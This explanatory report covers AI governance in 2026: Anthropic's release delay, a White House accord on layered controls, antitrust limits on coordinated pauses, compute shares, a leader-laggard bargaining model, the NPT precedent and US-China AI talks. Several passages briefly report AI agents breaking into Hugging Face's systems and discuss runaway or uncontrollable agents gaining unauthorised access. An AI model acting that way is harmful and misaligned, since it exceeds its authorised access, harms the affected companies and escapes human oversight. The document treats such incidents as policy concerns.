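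Rivals did not slow down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI had released a successor to the shelved Astra model by late November, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. By shelving Astra, OpenAI therefore probably lost weeks of sales from a better model rather than a whole model generation.

As Tech Trenches pointed out, outsiders cannot easily confirm the delay because they knew neither the original date nor when training would begin. Anthropic had told prospective investors about a delay of more than a month in a filing on 26 October, and a false statement in that filing would carry legal risk. The company therefore probably did move the date, but investors cannot check how firm the original plan was.

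Anthropic also kept selling new products, and released two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, although index funds were due to buy the stock that day. The company may have lost more through its earlier decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei thought this had probably given up much of a lead of several months.

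### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers of control that frontier developers should have:

- internal controls on what models can do during training and deployment, including whether they break into other systems;
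- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure. Illinois, by contrast, can fine developers that break its audit law.

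The accord does not call for anyone to slow down, so Zuckerberg's signature is easy to reconcile with the doubts he had about a slowdown two weeks earlier. It also calls for less than Amodei's first step, since occasional visits from an auditor could satisfy the third layer. Signing placed little burden on Nvidia because its main business is selling chips to the companies that would do most of the work.

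Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs Super Intelligence safety accord with tech CEOs* reported that the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and that the text allows that governments might later turn the measures into law. By late November the signatories were planning some joint guardrails, according to thezvi. Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators by then, but it had promised to do so before the accord.

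OpenAI separately published figures on how its models' perplexity had improved during pretraining. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The company asked others to publish their figures and proposed using the measure to pace development. A shared measure would help developers see who was speeding up, but this one would miss improvements made later in training, including those from the reinforcement learning that OpenAI had paused.

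### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal in themselves, and companies cannot defend them by pointing to their benefits. Courts judge other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. If OpenAI and Google agreed to delay their next models, a court might regard this as an agreement to limit output.

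Even the rule of reason might not protect developers who agree to pause for the sake of safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the rule weighs effects on competition and does not let an industry decide that competition itself is dangerous.

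A company that slows down on its own has not made an agreement, so Anthropic's delay does not raise this problem. Companies may also lobby together for a law that slows them all. A developer that wants its rivals to slow down therefore has a legal reason to ask for regulation, apart from any wish to burden them.

*Coordinated Pausing* proposes four ways for developers to pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. In the first, developers pause voluntarily, and public pressure supports the pause. In the second, they agree with each other to pause under certain conditions, which creates the clearest antitrust risk. In the third, one auditor tests several companies' models, and all the companies pause if any model fails. An auditor would reduce the need for rivals to share secrets, but the companies would still have agreed to stop. In the fourth, the law requires testing and pausing, so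 no private agreement is necessary.

Other proposals would change how the law treats cooperation. An article in the legal publication Lawfare suggests that Congress create safe harbours, which protect specified conduct from antitrust claims, and that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promise in guidance to judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The agencies could issue this guidance quickly, but it would not bind courts or stop private lawsuits. Joint research is also easier to defend than a joint pause. Amodei's second step would probably need a formal exemption from the government. Infobae reports that he requested one so that competitors could hold the necessary talks.

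An American antitrust exemption would not protect companies from competition authorities elsewhere. If it were too broad, executives could also use a safety meeting to divide up customers or delay a smaller rival's product. The exemption would work better if it covered only named subjects, such as test results and waiting periods, and let officials attend the meetings or read the records.

### Whether a slowdown protects the leader

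A company with the best model might welcome a pause that stops others from catching up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace. Karpf agreed that competition made AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, argued that incumbent laboratories with large legal teams would end up writing the rules aimed at them. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compared this to drug companies designing an approval process that keeps out cheaper generic medicines.

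Amodei replied in a post archived by The Code that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. He cited the exemptions in SB 1047 and SB 53, and testing plans that are stricter for frontier models than for others. He overstated the exemption in SB 53, which still puts some duties on frontier developers below its revenue threshold. But both bills spare most start-ups, so he answers much of Le Pogam's objection.

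A conditional promise to slow down does less to answer the suspicion that Anthropic wants to hold back OpenAI and Google. A waiting period might answer it, depending on which models have to wait. For example, a leading developer might finish each new model three months before its closest rival finishes an equally good one. If both must wait three months before using a new model in their research, the leader stays three months ahead. If only a model that beats every existing one has to wait, the rival can use its model immediately, because it only matches the leader's. Both then start their next round of research at the same time, and the leader loses its advantage.

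Anthropic's 14-day rule applies only to its models that advance the frontier, so it reduces the company's lead unless others copy it. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at all frontier laboratories. This could preserve the laboratories' ranking, although the leader still could not use its latest model to pull further ahead during the wait. It could keep selling that model in the meantime.

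Amodei has kept his position despite some change in the ranking of AI companies. On 18 November Google released a model that it said ranked first on an index of coding agents, and he published his call for a speed limit 12 days later. One index does not show that Anthropic had lost its lead, and a company that feared losing its lead would also have a reason to want everyone to slow down. According to thezvi, Anthropic has said that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei takes a more moderate view in his November essay, where he thinks a company that is not in the lead can still improve its rivals' practices, though less strongly.

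## Negotiations between countries with unequal computing power

If American developers slowed down, their Chinese competitors would not be obliged to do the same. Only governments can negotiate limits that cover both, and they would start from very unequal positions because most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States.

### How compute is divided

No government publishes a full count of its AI chips, so researchers estimate the numbers from company announcements, news reports and satellite images. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 500 large computing clusters. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the dataset, China had 15%, and all other countries combined had about 10%.

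The dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total in March 2025, and the missing clusters may be divided differently among countries. Chinese owners have good reason to hide clusters that contain restricted chips. If the dataset included Chinese clusters at only half the rate of others, China's real share would be about 26% and the American share about 65%.

These shares are also based on where the machines are, so a cluster in Malaysia counts as Malaysian even if a Chinese company rents all of it. Any treaty that limited national holdings would have to specify which country a rented chip belongs to. The figures are also old for a fast-growing industry. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading clusters doubled every nine months, and at that rate the largest one would be about five times as powerful by December 2026.

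### Why equal limits have unequal effects

Suppose country A holds 75 units of compute, B holds 15 and C holds 10. The numbers are invented, but they resemble the estimated shares of the United States, China and the rest of the world. The table shows what three simple limits would do.

| Limit | A | B | C | A's holdings compared with B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 15 | 10 | 5 times |
| Cap of 20 each | 20 | 15, can grow to 20 | 10, can grow to 20 | 1.3 times at first, then equal |
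| Freeze | 75 | 15 | 10 | 5 times |
| Cut of one third | 50 | 10 | 6.7 | 5 times |

The cap is the same for everyone, but only A has to shut anything down, losing 55 units, or 73% of its compute. B and C can keep building. B would gladly propose this cap, but A would refuse it without something valuable in return.

A freeze makes country A's lead over country B permanent. B loses nothing today, but it has to give up any plan to catch up. If the freeze counted chips instead of computing power, A could replace each chip with one twice as fast and reach 150 units, while B, without access to newer chips, stayed at 15.

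A proportional cut narrows the gap between A and B from 60 units to 40, but A still has five times as much. The cut looks fairer than a freeze because everyone gives something up, but it could leave B worse off. If training a frontier model takes 12 units, both A and B can train one before the cut, and only A can afterwards.

Governments could instead limit the size of a single training run. With a limit of 10 units, A could do seven runs of that size at once, while B and C could do one each. A would keep its advantage in experiments and in serving customers, so it might accept this limit more readily than a national cap.

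Equal caps are easier to agree on when the parties start roughly equal. The START I treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to about 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads each (Stafford and Trager, 2022, *The IAEA Solution*), and both had much larger arsenals to cut. A country with five times as much compute as its rival would need another reason to accept the same limit.

### A pact between a leader and a laggard

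Stafford and Trager model a bargain between two states in which the one that is behind gives up the race and the leader shares technology in return. The leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1 and may produce a discovery. Research can also cause a failure, such as an accident, that harms both states. After seeing the results, the state that is ahead can share any number of its discoveries.

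Any new discovery by the leading researcher might be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries it will take. The winner benefits in every later period, and the loser is harmed.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final breakthrough for itself. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts researching, both resume racing permanently.

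In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period, and two countries that both have it split that value, so the pact gives each country 0.45 from every new discovery. With only one country doing research, each loses an average of 0.25 per period to failures instead of 0.5. The laggard also saves its research cost of 1. In exchange, it gives up any chance at the breakthrough, from which the winner gains 1 per period and the loser loses 4.

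With these numbers, the pact holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the laggard has a good enough chance of overtaking it to prefer racing. If the leader is three or more ahead, it is confident enough of winning to stop sharing. Stafford and Trager call this need for an intermediate gap the Goldilocks effect.

Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. When losing the race lowers a country's payoff by only 1 instead of 4, the laggard would accept the pact however far behind it is, but the leader is no longer afraid enough of losing to share anything.

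The Goldilocks condition applies when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that a laggard would keep researching even with almost no chance of winning. If they are less valuable, a large enough gap in computing power can prevent a race, because the laggard either drops out or accepts a deal that protects the leader from the laggard's accidents. If they are too valuable, no gap can prevent a race.

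The leader could offer money instead, but that can fail where sharing works. Under such a deal, the laggard falls further behind with every discovery the leader makes, until the leader could stop paying without fear of a serious race. The laggard can foresee this and would resume racing before then, so the deal may never start. Sharing keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a serious race if the leader breaks its word.

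The pact can also hold when monitoring is poor. If the leader cannot detect secret research, the laggard may still comply when the breakthrough is probably far away or when failures are likely and damaging. If the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, the leader can share its discoveries on a fixed schedule. But the deal would collapse if bad luck left the leader with nothing new to share on a scheduled date.

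China may be too close to the United States in AI to accept such a pact. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the United States was ahead but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Export controls could widen the gap enough for China to prefer a deal, but they could also widen it so much that Washington would see no reason to offer one. Governments cannot tell which would happen, because nobody can count the discoveries that separate two countries.

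The United States isn't offering to share its technological lead either, and VOA reported that Trump does not want to. Sharing it would also be worth less to China than it is in the model, since Chinese developers already learn a good deal from published research and from using American products.

### The nuclear precedent

Stafford and Trager's main historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which the UN General Assembly approved in 1968. The treaty openly gave its members unequal duties. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons for the time being, while every other member promised not to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that it complied.

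The early American and Soviet draft of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered states without nuclear weapons little in return for agreeing not to build them. Many of these states, including allies of both superpowers, objected that it would permanently divide the world into nuclear "haves" and "have-nots". Their objections carried weight because a 1958 US intelligence estimate had judged several of them capable of building a weapon within ten years.

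From 1967, Washington and Moscow revised the draft. Article IV of the final treaty commits its members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful nuclear energy, and Article III requires that inspections not hamper economic development. The nuclear powers also promised to disarm eventually, but the treaty set no deadline. The states without weapons accepted a duty that inspectors could check immediately, partly in exchange for a promise to disarm that the nuclear powers could put off.

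The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may have worked well, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons although about 40 could make them. But military alliances also gave many countries less reason to want a bomb. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the treaty was a trade, because the United States had not committed to helping every state that joined and did help some that stayed out. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of civilian technology was still essential for winning over the countries that had to give up weapons.

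Some studies found that countries that received civilian nuclear help became more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. One of these studies also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a weapons programme less likely. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, most major suppliers helped only countries that joined non-proliferation agreements.

Separating what countries may share from what they must give up would be harder in an AI treaty than in a nuclear one. A reactor and a bomb need related knowledge but different equipment, whereas the same AI model can help one user fix software and another break into it.

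The NPT is also a poor guide to a deal between the United States and China because the main rivals of 1968, the United States and the Soviet Union, both already had nuclear weapons and wanted other countries to do without them. A joint American and Chinese offer to the rest of the world would be a closer parallel. A pact in which only China stopped would require it to accept the unequal status that many countries complained about in the 1960s, and China is much stronger than they were.

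### What the United States and China have agreed

The actual talks have avoided limits on compute. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two governments held their first AI dialogue shortly before President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. (American and Chinese officials had also discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president.)

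At the end of Xi's visit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their nearly identical statements. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and scheduled the next exchange "by November", while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue" and wrote "in November". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, but it kept its own.

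On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the United States restricted Chinese companies' rental of advanced chips abroad. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments described the results differently.

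| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | The two countries will set "joint guardrails" | The two countries should communicate more to guard against safety risks |
| Military use | A human must be involved in any major operation | AI must always remain under human control |
| Chips | Restrictions will continue | The new restrictions are a source of friction |

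Trump announced the guardrails on 20 November without saying what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. In September he was reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He could accept a deal with Xi and still consistently reject a global one, but the guardrails cannot restrain either country's developers until they have specific terms.

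Bessent described the military understanding on television, but VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out that the Chinese foreign ministry's report mentioned human control but no specific limits on military systems. It also asked whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Biden and Xi had made a narrower promise in November 2024, that humans would make decisions about using nuclear weapons.

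Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Checking would be difficult because an outsider who sees a missile launch cannot easily tell whether an officer made the decision or just accepted a computer's recommendation.

The incident channel is the most practical part of the agreement because neither side has to give up compute, and a warning about a runaway AI agent is useful to a country however many chips it has. But two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

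Experts interviewed by VOA suggested what should trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, proposed cases in which an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face would have met Triolo's test, because the agents broke into an American company's systems, but it might not have met Chan's.

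Triolo added that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has no national system, and the reports that California requires from developers go to the state. Washington could therefore promise to warn Beijing about incidents that companies don't have to report to the federal government. The channel gives the federal government a diplomatic reason, as well as domestic ones, to want mandatory reporting.

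China can bargain with its mineral exports as well as its own restraint in AI development. It has suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and it could tighten its controls on rare earths. The threat is powerful, but carrying it out could also hurt China. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quoted the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thought that reimposing the rare earth controls would destroy the trade truce. So far China has used this threat in disputes over tariffs and chips, and there is no public sign that it has offered minerals in exchange for limits on AI development.

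Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than a month before the truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that AI regulation is on the agenda. McGuire thought September's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

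### What countries with little compute can ask for

Most governments will never host a frontier developer. They want to buy good models and chips at affordable prices, to be able to build and run some systems themselves, and to help write standards that other countries would otherwise write for them.

How much a country with little computing power can demand depends on what the other side would lose by going elsewhere. If a developer saves money by building a data centre in a country with cheap electricity instead of at its next-best site, the country can ask for benefits worth up to that saving, perhaps as computing time reserved for local universities. If a neighbour offers equally cheap electricity, the country can ask for almost nothing.

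Countries with spare energy, such as the United Arab Emirates, can offer sites for data centres, but they need American permission to import the best chips. Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, KJZZ reported. Such a ban would deprive these countries of their most important customers and conflict with the new chip rule, which favours American operators of data centres abroad.

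A large market such as the EU can set conditions for selling there, while a small country probably has to join with others or copy the EU's rules. Mineral exporters can threaten to withhold supplies, but most would lose income they need, and buyers would look for other sources.

The Netherlands and Japan have little AI compute, but they are in a stronger bargaining position because their companies make equipment that advanced chip factories cannot easily replace. They do not fully control this advantage, however. The United States has pressed them to restrict sales to China, and the MATCH Act would add to that pressure.

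Countries with little compute would become more important if the large powers agreed to a cap. In the example with a cap of 20, country C holds 10 units and may build 10 more. Developers from A, which had to shut down 55 units, would want to rent that extra capacity. A and B would therefore need C's help to prevent evasion. In return for checking who its customers were, C could ask for access to models or chips, a bargain similar to that of the NPT.

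The United Nations gives countries with little computing power a voice in discussions about AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly, where each state has one vote, created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. No more than two panel members may have the same nationality, so the United States cannot fill the panel in proportion to its compute. The panel summarises evidence and the dialogue lets governments discuss it, but neither can supply countries with chips or give orders to developers.

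China's proposals put more emphasis on capacity. In July 2024, China sponsored a General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. A year later it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which might have its headquarters in Shanghai. Roytburg describes Beijing as courting other countries with open-source AI. Those countries can download the models for free, but they still need chips to run them.

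This generosity gains China users for its models and goodwill among countries that might support it against American export controls. But China asks for no restraint in return, so its offer resembles only half of the nuclear bargain. Stafford and Trager also assume that the leader shares technology it has already found to be safe. An open-weight model does not fit that assumption well if users can remove its safeguards.

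### The argument that rules hand victory to China

Opponents of domestic oversight rules often argue that China will not follow them. If a rule delays American developers by three months and Chinese developers carry on, China gains three months. A country that expects the most advanced AI to bring military power could reasonably decide that the extra safety isn't worth the delay. Countries here face the same prisoner's dilemma as two competing firms.

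Companies have made this argument while asking the government for lighter rules. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google's submission described a global competition in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri of Peking University, quotes both. OpenAI's warning supported its requests in the same submission for protection from state laws and liability, which would have saved it money regardless of any threat from China. By September 2026, OpenAI wanted mandatory national rules, although it still faced Chinese competition.

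Abiri calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it depends on three premises, all of them false.

Abiri disputes the premise that moving faster creates a lasting lead, arguing that AI capabilities spread too quickly. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safety rules gets only a brief advantage. These figures come from a report published in early 2025, and a small gap in test scores can coexist with a large gap in computing power. Even a brief lead could matter a lot if the leader used its AI to speed up its own research, which Amodei says has begun. Abiri's argument is therefore weaker against people who expect AI to improve itself rapidly than against those who expect steady competition.

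Another premise is that regulation slows innovation substantially. Abiri argues that clear rules often help innovation because they reduce uncertainty for companies and investors. He credits environmental standards with creating the electric car makers Tesla and BYD. But much of the research he cites concerns environmental rules, and the GDPR study described earlier found that European privacy law reduced profits. The effect on innovation depends on the rule. Publishing a safety framework takes a developer little time, so California's SB 53 can hardly make the United States lose its lead. The waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose would slow developers by design, so its supporters have to justify the delay.

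Abiri disputes the last premise, that a country becomes safer by racing without rules. According to Abiri, deregulation exposes the country to more cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, makes biological weapons easier to build in the medium term, and eventually leads the country to deploy systems that nobody can control. The events of 2026 support part of this argument, since a larger lead over China would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face.

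Domestic rules cannot stop an attack that uses a Chinese model. Bessent made this point after the Shenzhen summit, calling the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Abiri shows that both countries would be safer if neither raced, but not what one should do while the other continues.

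Chinese developers also face rules, though people who make this argument tend to assume they don't. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. Those rules deal largely with content the government wants to control, so they are no substitute for tests of catastrophic risk, but they do slow Chinese companies down. If the joint guardrails that Trump announced ever bound developers in both countries, American firms could no longer object that those duties applied only to them.
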